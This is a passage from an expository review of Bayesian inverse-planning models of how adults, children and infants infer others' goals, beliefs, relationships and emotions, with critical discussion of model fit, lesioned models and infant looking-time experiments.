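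M2 therefore fitted best in two experiments and M3 in the third. This is a problem for the theory if researchers may choose the goal prior after seeing the ratings, because some prior will nearly always fit. Baker and colleagues reply that viewers themselves choose the kind of goal that best explains the behaviour they see. To check this, they calculated the probability of each experiment's full set of paths under each model, without using the ratings. The paths were most probable under M2 in the first two experiments and under M3 in the third.

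The check supports their reply, but only for the top-ranked model. In the first experiment, the heuristic gave the paths a lower probability than any other model did, yet it fitted people's ratings second best. In the second, M3 ranked second on the paths but third on the ratings. This is a promising hypothesis about how people choose a prior, but it is not yet established, because there were only three experiments and the experimenters designed the paths to suggest particular kinds of goal.

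Baker and colleagues also say it is not yet clear whether these representations explain how people understand action outside the laboratory, but they argue that walking through a maze has much in common with more complex tasks. Later work has studied some of these tasks. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), for example, a planner-based model again beat heuristics on building-block tasks.

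### What the student wanted and what he believed

In the first food-truck experiment, 17 viewers from MIT's subject pool judged the student's beliefs as well as his desires. Baker and colleagues excluded one viewer for not understanding the instructions.

The animations varied the building, the student's starting place, his path and whether the far spot held a truck. At every step the screen showed which part of the map he could see. Viewers then rated, on seven-point scales, how much he liked each truck and how strongly he had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

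Baker and colleagues compared the full model, BToM, with three alternatives. Two were lesioned models, copies of BToM with one component removed. One of them, TrueBelief, assumes that the student always knows what is parked where, so it cannot represent a student who walks around the building hoping to find a truck that is not there.

The NoCost model keeps the student's beliefs but removes the penalty for each step. He then loses nothing by going to look for the Mexican truck, because he can always come back to the Korean one. He would go even if he thought the Mexican truck was very unlikely to be there, so his walk reveals very little about what he believes.

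The third alternative, the motion heuristic, is a cue-based model that maps visible features straight to judgements, without a planner or a model of a mind. It uses the student's movement towards each truck and towards the alternatives, and adds a fixed bias for each kind of rating. Baker and colleagues fitted five weights for desires and five for beliefs to match its output to people's ratings as closely as possible.

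| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BToM | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The last column shows results from the second experiment. In the first, TrueBelief's score for beliefs is unsurprising, because a model in which beliefs always match the facts cannot predict ratings of false beliefs. The scores for desires are more informative, because both lesioned models represent desires but still predict them worse than BToM does. Baker and colleagues conclude that inferences about beliefs and desires depend on each other, so a model needs both even if we only want to predict one. We would expect this from the calculations in the previous section.

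The motion heuristic is a more serious rival. Its correlation with people's belief ratings was 0.77, against 0.78 for BToM. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions mostly fall into two clusters, with little variation within each, and cover a narrower range than people's ratings. Correlation largely hides this fault because it measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. The reply is fair, but if a model that does little more than sort the scenes into two groups can reach 0.77, BToM's 0.78 is not strong evidence for the finer detail of its belief inferences.

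A similar doubt applies to desires. The scenes fall into seven types, according to how many trucks are present and what the student does, such as going straight to the near truck or looking at the far spot and coming back. Within each type, the scenes differ only in details such as the shape of the building or the starting place. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, BToM's predictions for individual scenes had almost no relation to people's desire ratings (partial correlation 0.066, 95% interval −0.067 to 0.20).

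Baker and colleagues explain that people's desire ratings hardly varied between scenes of the same type, so there was little for the model to predict. BToM also predicted about a third as much variation in desires as in beliefs. This defence is reasonable, but it changes the meaning of the 0.91 correlation. That figure comes from 219 average ratings, three for each of 73 scenes, but the agreement lies almost entirely in how the model ranks three trucks across seven types of scene, which is 21 numbers. When the researchers replaced the model's prediction for each scene with its average for that type, the correlation with people's desire ratings was 0.95, so the model's distinctions between scenes of the same type did not improve the fit.

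For beliefs, the finer distinctions did help. People's belief ratings varied within types, and after Baker and colleagues controlled for the averages, the predictions for individual scenes still had a partial correlation of 0.28 with those ratings. This is modest evidence for the detailed calculation, but stronger evidence than the headline figure.

The model agrees with people even on some details that nobody designed it to capture. In some animations, the student comes round the building and pauses for one frame when he first sees the far spot, and then the animation ends. If a truck is parked there, both people and the model treat the pause as slight evidence that he had hoped for a different one. If the spot is empty, the pause doesn't help tell which missing truck he wanted. It is not obvious how the motion heuristic's weights could express this difference.

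The design produced 78 scenes in which the student avoided obstacles and stopped at a truck that was present, but Baker and colleagues used only 73. They left out the other five because the student's behaviour was inconsistent with rational agency. This is unlikely to have changed the correlations much, but it means the experiment did not test the cases that are hardest for the theory to explain. In his thesis, Baker describes what observers do as "explanation by rationalization", and the five omitted scenes had no good rationalisation. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) points out that most models of this kind treat mistakes only as random noise in single actions, which leaves out mistaken plans and goals.

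As in the mazes, the viewers answered from a list. They rated three possible beliefs about one parking spot, but the student might also have believed that the Korean truck had a long queue or that it was about to rain. Rating scales cannot show which of the many beliefs a person might hold observers would choose to mention, a question Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025) study in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*. The campus is also empty of other people. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) notes that standard tests of inverse planning leave out social context even for actions that people commonly perform around others, such as fetching food. A real student might walk past the Korean truck to avoid someone in the queue.

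### Finding the hidden carts

In the second experiment of 2017, viewers had to infer a fact about the world from the student's path, namely which food cart was in which place. The carts sold Afghan, Burmese and Colombian food, and the three places were to the north, west and east. Viewers knew that the student liked Afghan food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghan cart, the Burmese cart or both might be closed. The Colombian cart was always open. For each path, viewers rated the six possible arrangements of the carts from 0 to 10.

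On one path, the student sees the north cart from the entrance, walks until he can see the west cart, then turns back and eats at the north one. The north cart can't be the Afghan one, because he would have eaten there immediately if it had been open and could not have eaten there later if it had been closed. If it were the Colombian one, he would have checked the east before settling for it, since a cart he liked better would have been there and might have been open. So the north cart must be Burmese. He went west hoping for Afghan food, found the Afghan cart closed, and knew that only the Colombian cart was left. Viewers overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, and BToM also predicted it.

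Other paths are more ambiguous. If the student goes west and eats there, the west cart is probably Afghan, but it could be Burmese if he saw that the Afghan cart in the north was closed. If he has turned away from both the north and the west, those places probably hold the Burmese and Colombian carts, but the path doesn't show which is where. Viewers' ratings reflected these differences. When the student had turned away from two carts, the ratings were similar whether the path stopped there or continued to the third. BToM explains this similarity because, once he has turned away, his next steps are predictable and add little information.

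BToM's correlation with the average ratings was 0.91 (95% interval 0.86 to 0.94). The other three models had wide intervals, but none extended above 0.83. The lesions lower the fit for the same reasons as before. A student who already knew where everything was would have no reason to search, so TrueBelief has to treat his search as error. And if steps take no effort, an observer learns less from his not going to look in the east.

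This experiment is stronger than the others in some respects. Baker and colleagues recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and lost 24 to a server error, which left 176. They also tested BToM on a kind of judgement it was not designed for. They gave the model the new map, the possible arrangements and the student's preferences, and changed β from 2.5 to 1.5, but kept its account of how the student sees, believes and plans.

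The motion heuristic needed a completely new set of 48 weights, eight for each of the six arrangements, and still reached only 0.61. That is probably too many weights to set reliably from 114 average ratings. The heuristic may also use the wrong cues, since it records motion towards each place, but the student's reasons are easier to infer from the places he looked at and then left. A cue-based model with a weight for turning away might have done considerably better, so the result is stronger evidence against this heuristic than against cues in general.

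The instructions also weaken the evidence that people have a folk theory of rational action. Viewers read that the student would always search until he found the cart he liked best among those that were open. Someone who took this as a rule could solve many of the paths as logic puzzles, as in the example above, without already assuming that people act rationally. The experiment shows that people can reason backwards from a rational plan when they know the agent follows one. The food-truck animations, whose viewers were not given such a rule, are better evidence that people assume rationality without being told to.

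How far the full model outperforms its simpler rival depends on what the observer has to infer. When viewers judged which visible letter an agent was approaching, the last step predicted their answers nearly as well as the whole path, with correlations only 0.01 apart. The best planning model's correlation was 0.42 higher than the heuristic's when viewers predicted a detour from a new starting place, and 0.30 higher when they located carts they could not see. The motion heuristic was also far behind on the student's desires, probably because his favourite truck was often missing from the map, so he could not walk towards it. A planner and a good rule of thumb give different answers when the observer has to apply a goal to a new route or explain a path by something out of sight. In simple scenes their answers are almost the same, so a high correlation there is weak evidence of which one people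 use.

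## Later experiments: objects, emotion, relationships and language

The student in the food-truck experiments moves around a map alone, without handling objects or speaking. Later studies modelled agents with bodies, companions, reputations and language. These studies still inverted a forward planner, but each had to add variables that the maze and food-truck experiments did not need. This raises the worry that the account could never be wrong if it can add a variable for each new kind of behaviour.

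### Moving objects and leaving traces

A step in a maze changes only the agent's position, but removing a block from a tower may bring down whatever rests on it, so a planner that handles objects also has to predict what will fall. GenEA (generative embodied agent), the planner in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, plans at three levels. The first chooses an action, such as picking up a block or fixing it in its final place. The second works out the path of the hand, with a small random error in where it ends. The third, a physics engine like those in video games, calculates how the blocks settle. GenEA repeats this from each new arrangement until the blocks match the goal.

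The probability of a plan π has the same form as softmax choice:

P(π | goal) ∝ exp(−κC(π))

C(π) is the cost of the plan, measured as the kinetic energy of the movements, and κ plays the same role as β. The maze models apply this rule to each step, whereas GenEA applies it to the whole plan.

In the first experiment, 60 people looked at pictures of five coloured blocks. In some trials they saw a person's hands on certain blocks and rated which of two final arrangements the person was aiming for. In others they saw the first and last arrangements and rated which of two opening moves the person had made. GenEA's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.88 across 17 problems. In a second experiment, 60 people judged from 22 pairs of pictures whether someone had used one hand or two, and GenEA's predictions correlated with their judgments at 0.93.

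The most informative comparison was with a version of GenEA with its physics engine removed, which amounts to standard task-and-motion planning from robotics. In one problem, lifting the red block lets the blocks it supports drop into their final places, so two one-handed actions finish the job. A planner that doesn't simulate gravity can't find that plan. GenEA fitted the ratings significantly better than this model in both experiments. It also beat simple heuristics and OpenAI's GPT-5, which received the same pictures. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, so that comparison is out of date. The heuristics were also weak baselines. In the second experiment, the heuristic answered "one hand" if one block had moved and "two hands" if more had.

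In a third experiment, 60 people rated how difficult it would be for an agent to cross a row of platforms, and their ratings correlated with GenEA's at 0.91. People and GenEA both rated wooden platforms as harder to cross than heavier stone ones of the same shape, while the model without physics rated them the same. The destination was given, so the experiment tested the forward planner without goal inference, which the maze and food-truck studies did not do.

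Observers sometimes see no action at all. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger showed 40 people plans of a small room with up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners and a pile of cookie crumbs on the floor. Someone had already walked through the room and left, and participants rated which door the person had used and which corner they had been heading for.

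The model has to add up over every path the person might have taken:

P(crumbs | door, goal) = Σ P(crumbs | path) P(path | door, goal)

The last factor is the usual forward planner. The other is new and describes how actions leave traces. Lopez-Brau and colleagues assumed that the crumbs were equally likely to fall at any point on the path, so if a path of n steps crosses the square where the crumbs were found, the probability of their falling there is 1/n. If a five-step path and a ten-step path both cross that square, the crumbs are twice as likely to fall there on the shorter path.

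Across 23 rooms, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with people's average ratings. In some rooms the crumbs revealed the goal but not the door, and people's ratings showed the same uncertainty as the model's predictions. But the instructions contributed to this match by telling viewers that the person was equally likely to enter by any door and would go directly to one goal. The 2017 cart experiment similarly told its viewers how the student would search.

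### Planning around other people

An agent can also have a goal that concerns another agent's goal. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman and colleagues modelled a helper as an agent whose reward rises when another agent does well, and a hinderer as one whose reward falls. Pushing someone down a corridor may help or hinder them, depending on where they wanted to go. The helper therefore needs a model of the other agent's plan, and the observer has to reason about one planner inside another. When adults watched two figures interact in a maze, this model fitted their judgements better than a model that used only perceptual cues. Infants also respond differently to helpers and hinderers.

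In the relationships study, two people act together, and what they do depends on how close they are. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* treats closeness as a feature of the environment, rather like a wall. Two people at a food truck could each take bites from one burrito, fetch a knife and divide it, or leave. The model gives each joint action a utility:

U(a) = w₁ × d × g(a) − w₂ × effort(a) − w₃ × risk(a) × (1 − I)^γ

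Here d is how much the pair want the food, and g(a) is how fully the action gets it for them. Risk is how far the action exposes them to each other, for example through saliva. Their intimacy, I, ranges from 0 for the most formal relationship to 1 for the closest. As I rises, the last term shrinks, so sharing becomes less uncomfortable. The parameter γ sets the shape of that decline.

A simplified case shows what this does to an observer's inferences. Suppose the pair can only share bites or walk away, and walking away has a utility of 0. Let sharing have g = 1, risk = 1 and no effort, with w₁ = 4, w₃ = 3 and γ = 1. Their desire is either strong (0.75) or weak (0.25), with equal priors. Softmax and Bayes' rule then give:

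| What the observer concludes | Formal pair (I = 0) | Close pair (I = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong desire, after they share | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Weak desire, after they walk away | 0.64 | 0.85 |

Couples mind sharing food much less than near-strangers do, so two near-strangers who bite the same burrito must want it badly, and a couple who refuse to share one probably don't want it much.

People reasoned in this way about 16 stories of food sharing. In Study 1a, 481 people read how close two characters were and how hard it would be to share more hygienically, and rated the characters' desire before and after learning what they did. In Study 1b, 237 people were not told whether a knife or spare cup was at hand and had to infer that as well. If two characters in a formal relationship bit the same burrito, participants were more inclined to think the knives were far away. Across the two studies,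 the model's predictions correlated at 0.991 with the average changes in rating. A "vanilla" version without the discomfort term gave nearly the same answers whatever the relationship.

In Study 2, 359 people did the reverse and inferred the relationship from the action. They took sharing bites as a sign of closeness, but a weaker one if the pair were very hungry or a knife was hard to get. A model that treated sharing as a direct cue to intimacy also linked sharing to closeness, but it missed the effects of hunger and of how hard a knife was to get. Study 3 replaced food with other kinds of exposure, such as lending earbuds, sleeping under one blanket or comparing salaries. The full model's correlations were 0.987 and 0.988.

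A language model, Llama 3.3, generated the other actions the pair might have taken, usually two to four, so the experimenters did not have to write them by hand. It also scored every action for effort and risk. This eases one limitation of the maze experiments, in which the map determined the possible actions. The inverse planning model still treats the pair as a single agent, so it cannot represent someone who shares reluctantly.

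### From motives to emotions

In *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (2023), Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied a British game show in which two players secretly choose to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that player takes everything. If both steal, neither gets anything. For a player who cares only about money, stealing is never worse than splitting, yet contestants split about half the time.

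The model therefore adds two social preferences to money. Leaving out its rescaling of large sums, the expected utility of a player's choice is:

U(a) = Σ P(b) × [w₁ × money − w₂ × ahead − w₃ × behind]

The sum runs over the opponent's two possible choices b, weighted by how likely the player thinks each one is. "Ahead" is how much more the player would get than the opponent, and "behind" is how much less. With a pot of 100 and weights of 1, 0.6 and 0.3, a player who is 80% sure that the opponent will split expects 34 from splitting and 32 from stealing, so leans towards splitting. A player who is only 50% sure expects 10 from splitting and 20 from stealing, so leans towards stealing. An observer who sees someone split therefore learns about their sense of fairness and their trust in the opponent together, much as an observer could infer the student's belief and desire together from his walk.

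The show also has an audience, so players may want to look generous or impossible to exploit. In the model, each player therefore applies the observer's inference to himself, predicting what people will conclude about his values from each choice. This adds three reputational preferences, one for each of the first three preferences.

Inverse planning infers these preferences and beliefs from the player's choice. A second stage compares them with the outcome and calculates 19 quantities, which Houlihan and colleagues call computed appraisals. Some measure how good the result was for the player or how much it differed from what he expected. Others compare it with what would have happened if he or his opponent had chosen differently. The last stage uses the appraisals to predict the strengths of 20 emotions, including envy, guilt and relief. The model learned its definitions of these emotions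 from the predictions of 554 people who had watched an explanation of the game, rather than using definitions offered by psychologists.

Houlihan and colleagues then tested it on 1,512 people's predictions for 20 players, each introduced by a photograph and a short description such as "Software engineer at Google". They measured the match with a concordance coefficient, which resembles a correlation but also falls if the model's numbers are consistently too high or too low. The full model scored 0.854. A version that did not infer the player's motives from his choice scored 0.762, and one limited to money scored 0.663.

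The gap between 0.854 and 0.762 is modest because much of the pattern follows from the game's result, since winners feel joy and losers feel disappointment whatever their motives. It is harder to predict how people's expectations differ between two players in the same position. People thought the engineer would mind being left behind more than a city councillor would, so they expected him to feel more envy if he split and his opponent stole. The full model scored 0.439 on such differences, and the two lesioned models scored 0.089 and 0.116. This larger gap is better evidence for inverse planning, although the full model still leaves a good deal unexplained and was given other people's ratings of what each player cared about.

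Houlihan and colleagues set out to model people's theory of emotion and did not check how the contestants felt. They note that people make systematic errors in predicting how others will react.

### Talking about beliefs

In the food-truck experiments, people rated beliefs from a short list. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, asked 100 people to judge English sentences about beliefs, such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1." The player was looking for one of four gems, some behind locked doors that opened only with a key of the same colour. The keys were in closed boxes, and the player knew what each box held, but the people judging the sentences did not.

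A language model translated each sentence into a logical formula, and the program added up the probabilities of all the inferred mental states in which the formula was true. If the player needed a blue key and walked past box 1, people and the model both inferred that the player did not believe box 1 held a blue key. The model's judgments correlated with people's at 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for beliefs. A rule that the player always moves closer to the gem, ignoring keys, reached 0.17 for goals and at most 0.19 for beliefs. These results support using a planner more strongly than the simple mazes did, because fetching a key often means walking away from the gem.

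People did not quite follow Bayes' rule, however. "There is a red key in box 1 or box 2" is true in more possible worlds than "There is a red key in box 1", so it should start with a higher probability. Viewers ignored this. The model reached 0.92 only when it gave every statement a prior of 0.5, and fell to 0.86 when it gave every arrangement of the boxes the same prior. With the first choice, its answer becomes:

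P(actions | statement) / [P(actions | statement) + P(actions | not statement)]

This measures how strongly the player's actions support the statement over its denial. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't standard Bayesian reasoning, but think it makes sense if people attribute a belief only when they have evidence for it. If they are right, the planner's likelihoods matter more here than the prior does.

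Because the player knows everything, inferring the player's belief is the same as inferring what is in the boxes. The experiment therefore contains no false beliefs, which were what made the food-truck model necessary. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version without that restriction. This version handles false belief, uncertainty and comparisons of likelihood. Its ratings correlated highly with human ratings, while those of lesioned models and two multimodal language models of that time, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, did not.

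Speaking is an action, so an observer can also infer a speaker's mental states from their choice of words. Suppose a person across the table asks for "the small cup" and you can see only one cup. The speaker wouldn't need the word "small" unless they could also see a bigger cup, so there is probably one on their side that you can't see. Jara-Ettinger and Rubio-Fernandez (2021), in *Quantitative mental state attributions in language understanding*, found that people draw graded inferences about mental states from short referring expressions like this, and adjust those inferences after brief exposure to how a particular speaker talks. A probabilistic model matched people's judgements, while a model that attributed mental states by deduction did not.

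### What each domain added

| Domain | Latent variables and other additions |
|---|---|
| Handling blocks | The body's movements, errors of the hand, falling objects |
| Crumbs in a room | The unseen path, a rule for how actions leave traces |
| Helping and hindering | A weight on another agent's reward, a model of that agent's plan |
| Sharing food or space | The pair's intimacy, the discomfort of exposure |
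| Splitting or stealing | Two kinds of concern for fairness, three for reputation, 19 appraisals |
| Statements about belief | A logical form for each sentence |
| Referring expressions | What the speaker knows, and how that speaker usually talks |

All of the studies keep the assumption that people tend to choose what serves their goals. Most of their additions to the model describe an action's drawbacks, value or consequences. The belief-statement study adds a way to query the model rather than a new cause of behaviour.

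### Could such a framework fit anything?

The worry about flexibility is most serious if researchers choose a variable after seeing people's answers and then adjust its weight to match them. It applies least to the cookie-crumb experiment, because Lopez-Brau and colleagues set all the parameters, including the cost of a step and the reliability of the planner, before collecting any data. The correlation of 0.94 is therefore not a result of fitting the parameters to people's answers.

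The block experiments also hold up fairly well. The researchers preregistered them, publicly filing the pictures, rival heuristics and analyses beforehand. They set the errors of the hand from the geometry of the task, not from people's ratings. GenEA outperformed the version without physics under every cost measure and value of κ they tried. It also predicted how quickly people answered, but in the experiment about hands the version without physics did so equally well. In moving from blocks to platforms, the planner kept its three levels but received new actions, a new body and a different physics engine, so the architecture carried over more than a finished model did.

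All six experiments in the relationships study were preregistered, but the researchers added to the model after examining the first version's errors. When an observed action is surprising, the addition gives more weight to alternatives that bear on the question. The researchers fitted its strength separately in five experiments, with values from 0.42 to 8.85. In Studies 1b and 3a, where people inferred desire and physical circumstances together, the full model predicted individual answers better than the vanilla model only with the addition. In Study 3b, the addition made the predictions slightly worse.

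The correlations of 0.99 can also mislead. The figure for Study 1 compares 48 averages, each taken over 16 stories and many readers. Individual answers varied much more, and differences between experimental conditions and stories account for only 24% to 50% of that variation, depending on the judgement. In Study 1a, adding intimacy to the vanilla model made one reader's full set of answers only about 8% more probable. In Study 2a, the full model had a similarly small advantage over the direct-cue model. The averages show an effect of intimacy that the vanilla model cannot produce, so intimacy belongs in the theory, but it explains a rather small part of any one reader's answers.

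A better reply to the worry is that these models rule out some results. In the burrito example, whatever positive weights are chosen, sharing is no stronger evidence of desire between partners than between near-strangers. If readers had judged it stronger, refitting the weights could not have made that version of the model match their judgements. Inverse planning as a whole is harder to refute, since someone could always propose another variable. It is more like a programme for building theories than a single theory, and the evidence supports particular models built within it.

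A real variable, unlike one that is merely convenient, should work elsewhere with its weight unchanged. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* includes one such test. Weights fitted to the four food experiments predicted the judgements about earbuds, blankets and salaries with a correlation of 0.977, against 0.988 for weights fitted to those judgements directly. This is good evidence that one notion of intimacy applies to both sets of stories. But the test was not preregistered, it refitted the parameters that describe how readers respond, and the non-food stories had the same structure as the food stories. None of the studies used fitted values from another group's domain, for example by using the intimacy model to predict which players would split the pot.

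The emotion model is the most flexible of these models, with up to 380 weights linking 19 appraisals to 20 emotions. Houlihan and colleagues guarded against overfitting by pushing weights towards zero and testing on players left out of the fitting. They did not compare it with a model that learned to predict emotions directly from the two choices and the size of the pot. They argue that such a model would not explain why those features matter to a player. That is true, but the comparison could still have shown how much of the 0.854 depends on modelling motives. Given the same choices and pot, the simpler model would have to predict the same envy for the engineer and the councillor, so differences between players would remain the better test of whether motives are needed.

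Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults recruited online, and the studies of relationships, crumbs and belief statements recruited only in the United States. This may matter little for walking across a room, but it matters more for sharing food, greeting people with a kiss or discussing salaries, which are ordinary in some places even between people who are not close. The language model that scored the risk of each action was also American and was told to answer as a regular adult from the United States, so its scores and the participants' judgments reflected similar norms. The study suggests that closeness may reduce discomfort everywhere, while the actions that cause discomfort differ from place to place. Researchers could test this by using local risk scores and keeping the formula the same. If the formula then needed another variable in each country, the worry about flexibility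 would be much harder to answer.

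## Infants and children

The adults in these experiments may have learned from conversation, stories or school that people act sensibly, so their judgements cannot show whether the assumption depends on language. Infants are a better test. They can't give ratings, so psychologists measure how long they look at what they are shown.

### How looking time works

In a typical looking-time experiment, an infant repeatedly watches much the same short animation until she starts to lose interest, a process called habituation. The experimenter then shows her two new versions and measures how long she looks at each. If infants look longer at one version, researchers usually infer that it surprised them.

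In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (Liu and Spelke, 2017), each infant sat on the lap of a caregiver, who kept their eyes closed to avoid influencing the infant. A trial ended when the infant looked away for two seconds in a row or had looked for 60 seconds in total. The test began after six to twelve trials, once the infant's looking time over the last three had fallen below half that of the first three. The researcher who timed the looks did not know which version was playing, and two people later timed every test trial again from video.

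Infants may look longer for reasons other than surprise. They may like fast movement, or they may be amused. *Amazed or Amused* (2026) points out that infants also smile and laugh at some unusual events when people enact them. Careful experimenters make the surprising version the more familiar one, so that an interest in novelty would work against the predicted result. They also show a control group the same movements in a setting where neither version should be surprising.

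In *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995), Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró tested one-year-olds with the jumping circle that Csibra and Gergely later used to illustrate the principle of rational action. Once the infants were used to seeing the circle jump over a block to reach its goal, the experimenters removed the block, and the circle either jumped as before or went straight to the goal. The infants looked longer at the jump, even though the straight path was new to them. A control group had first seen the circle jump when the block was not in its way, so the jump had always been unnecessary, and these infants did not look longer at it.

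In 2003 Csibra, Bíró, Koós and Gergely tested infants on scenes that were partly hidden. Twelve-month-olds inferred the goal of a chase without seeing it completed. They also inferred from the way a figure jumped that there was an obstacle behind a screen, and looked longer if there turned out to be none. Nine-month-olds failed both tasks. Baker and colleagues summarise this line of research by saying that infants who know any two of the environment, the action and the goal can infer the third, and they formalise this scheme in their maze models.

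### Do infants expect agents to save effort?

An infant could pass the 1995 test without any idea of effort, just by expecting things to move straight towards their goals when nothing blocks them. Liu and Spelke tested simple rules of this kind in three experiments, each with 20 infants of about six months.

Infants watched animations in which a red ball with eyes and a smile set off towards a blue cone. A grey barrier fell in its path, and the ball backed away and jumped over it. During habituation, the barriers were between 3 and 6 units high, and the ball always jumped 3.5 units higher than the barrier. The test barrier was only 1 unit high. The ball cleared it with either a low jump of 4.5 units, which was new, or a high jump of 9.5 units, which the infants had seen before. A rule about straight paths cannot distinguish these jumps, because both are curved.

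| Barrier during habituation | Barrier at test | High jump | Low jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the way | In the way | 16.2 s | 11.4 s |
| Beyond the goal | Beyond the goal | 11.2 s | 12.8 s |
| Beyond the goal | In the way | 12.5 s | 10.2 s |

The infants in the first row looked longer at the high jump, by an average of 0.70 standard deviations. In the second row, which controls for a general liking of high or fast movement, the difference was too small to be reliable. But the contrast between the two groups was weak, and it lost statistical significance when Liu and Spelke removed one unusually influential infant (p rose from 0.042 to 0.081).

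The infants in the first row might also have learned during habituation that this ball was efficient, or that it always cleared a barrier by the same margin. Those in the third row could not have learned either of these things, because they had seen only pointless jumps. They still looked longer at the high jump once a barrier was in the way, with an effect size of 0.63. Liu and Spelke conclude that infants have a general expectation that agents will minimise costs, and that they apply it to new situations. The third experiment is good evidence for this, though Liu and Spelke acknowledge that infants might understand "cost" only as the length or indirectness of a path.

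They also noted that nobody had shown whether infants weigh costs against rewards. Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke tested this later the same year in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, which reports three experiments with 80 infants. The infants saw an agent that would jump a low barrier but not a medium one to reach one goal, and a medium barrier but not a high one to reach the other. The agent then chose between the two goals with nothing in the way, and the infants looked longer when it chose the goal it had worked less hard to reach.

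Suppose that crossing the three barriers takes 1, 2 and 3 units of effort. The agent's choices then imply that the first goal is worth between 1 and 2 units to it, and the second between 2 and 3. The agent had reached both goals equally often, so an infant who only counted successes would have no reason to expect it to choose one over the other. The other two experiments varied the width of a gap and the steepness of a slope instead of the height of a barrier, and found the same result. Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that infants use an abstract variable such as force, work or effort.

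Researchers also modelled the infants' expectations as Bayesian inference, but the looking times can be explained without it. An infant who ranked the two goals by the largest barrier the agent had jumped for each would also look longer when the agent chose the lower-ranked goal. The average difference in a group's looking times between two events shows only which event the infants expected less. To show that infants hold anything like a posterior probability, researchers would have to show that looking time varies with the strength of the evidence, as adults' ratings do.

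Expectations about goals and costs must start without speech or schooling, since six-month-olds have neither. They are not necessarily innate, because six-month-olds have spent half a year watching people. *The impact of salient action effects* offers some evidence that experience plays a role. In that study, six-month-olds did not look ahead to the object that a hand was about to grasp. Seven-month-olds did if the grasp had a striking effect, and eleven-month-olds did even without one. Liu and Spelke cite evidence that sensitivity to cost doesn't depend only on infants' own experience of acting, but they leave its origin open.

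Studies of where infants look before an action is complete also differ on when the actor's goal starts to guide infants' gaze. Ganglmayer (2019) describes a well-known finding that 11-month-olds expect a hand to reach for the same object as before, even after that object has swapped places with another, but notes that other studies found this only at later ages.

### The naive utility calculus

In 2016 Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Schulz and Tenenbaum proposed that people, from early childhood, understand actions through what they called a naive utility calculus:

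U(a) = R(a) − C(a)

In the naive utility calculus, observers expect an agent to choose the action with the highest utility, which is the action's reward minus its cost. This is the simplest form of the forward planner in the maze models, but those models gave every agent the same cost for a step, whereas the calculus lets both reward and cost differ between agents. Reaching a tall shelf takes everyone some effort but takes a poor climber more, and a biscuit is worth more to someone who likes biscuits. An observer who knows either the reward or the cost can use the agent's choice to infer the other.

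Jara-Ettinger, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2015) ran four experiments with 96 children aged five and six. In one experiment, children met two puppets, one that liked cookies more than crackers and one that liked both equally. The cookies were on a high box and the crackers on a low one, and both puppets took the crackers. When asked which puppet could not climb, children tended to choose the one that preferred cookies.

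Both puppets had taken the crackers, so their movements alone were not enough to identify the one that could not climb. Suppose that cookies are worth 10 and crackers 4 to the first puppet, that both are worth 5 to the second, and that the effort of climbing subtracts 3 for a puppet that can climb. If the first puppet could climb, it would gain 7 from the cookies and 4 from the crackers, so it would probably choose the cookies. The second would gain only 2 from the cookies and 5 from the crackers, so it would probably take the crackers even if it could climb. With softmax choice, β = 0.5 and equal priors, the probability that the first puppet is the one that cannot climb is 0.82.

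A child could get the same answer from a rule such as "if you want something and don't take it, you can't reach it". This rule is still about wants and abilities, so the result is good evidence that children relate the two. It is weaker evidence that they calculate with quantities, since the question offered only two answers.

The same reasoning applies to people who refuse to help. If helping would be easy, a refusal suggests that the person places little value on helping, but if it would be hard, the effort may explain the refusal. Jara-Ettinger, Tenenbaum and Schulz showed toddlers two puppets, one of which could work a toy more easily than the other. When both refused to help, toddlers judged the less competent one to be nicer, although they generally preferred the competent one.

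### False beliefs

Evidence that young children understand false beliefs is much less secure. In the standard test, a character puts an object in one place, and somebody moves it while the character is away. The child is then asked where the character will look for it. Children typically pass at about age four, according to *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025). Younger children usually point to where the object really is.

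Scott (2021) argues that younger children can represent false beliefs but fail the standard test because it demands too much processing. A child has to understand the question, keep track of two locations and hold back the true answer. Researchers therefore turned to tests without questions. In 2007 Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked ahead to the place where an agent falsely believed an object was. Many researchers cited this as evidence that false-belief understanding begins well before age four.

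The result has not held up. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), including two of the original researchers, tested 160 children aged 24 to 26 months. They kept as closely as possible to the original animations and procedure. Only about half the children looked to the right place even when they didn't need to consider a belief, so the task could not test false-belief understanding. Kampis and colleagues conclude that an important piece of evidence for this understanding in infants can no longer be used, but they leave open whether infants have it.

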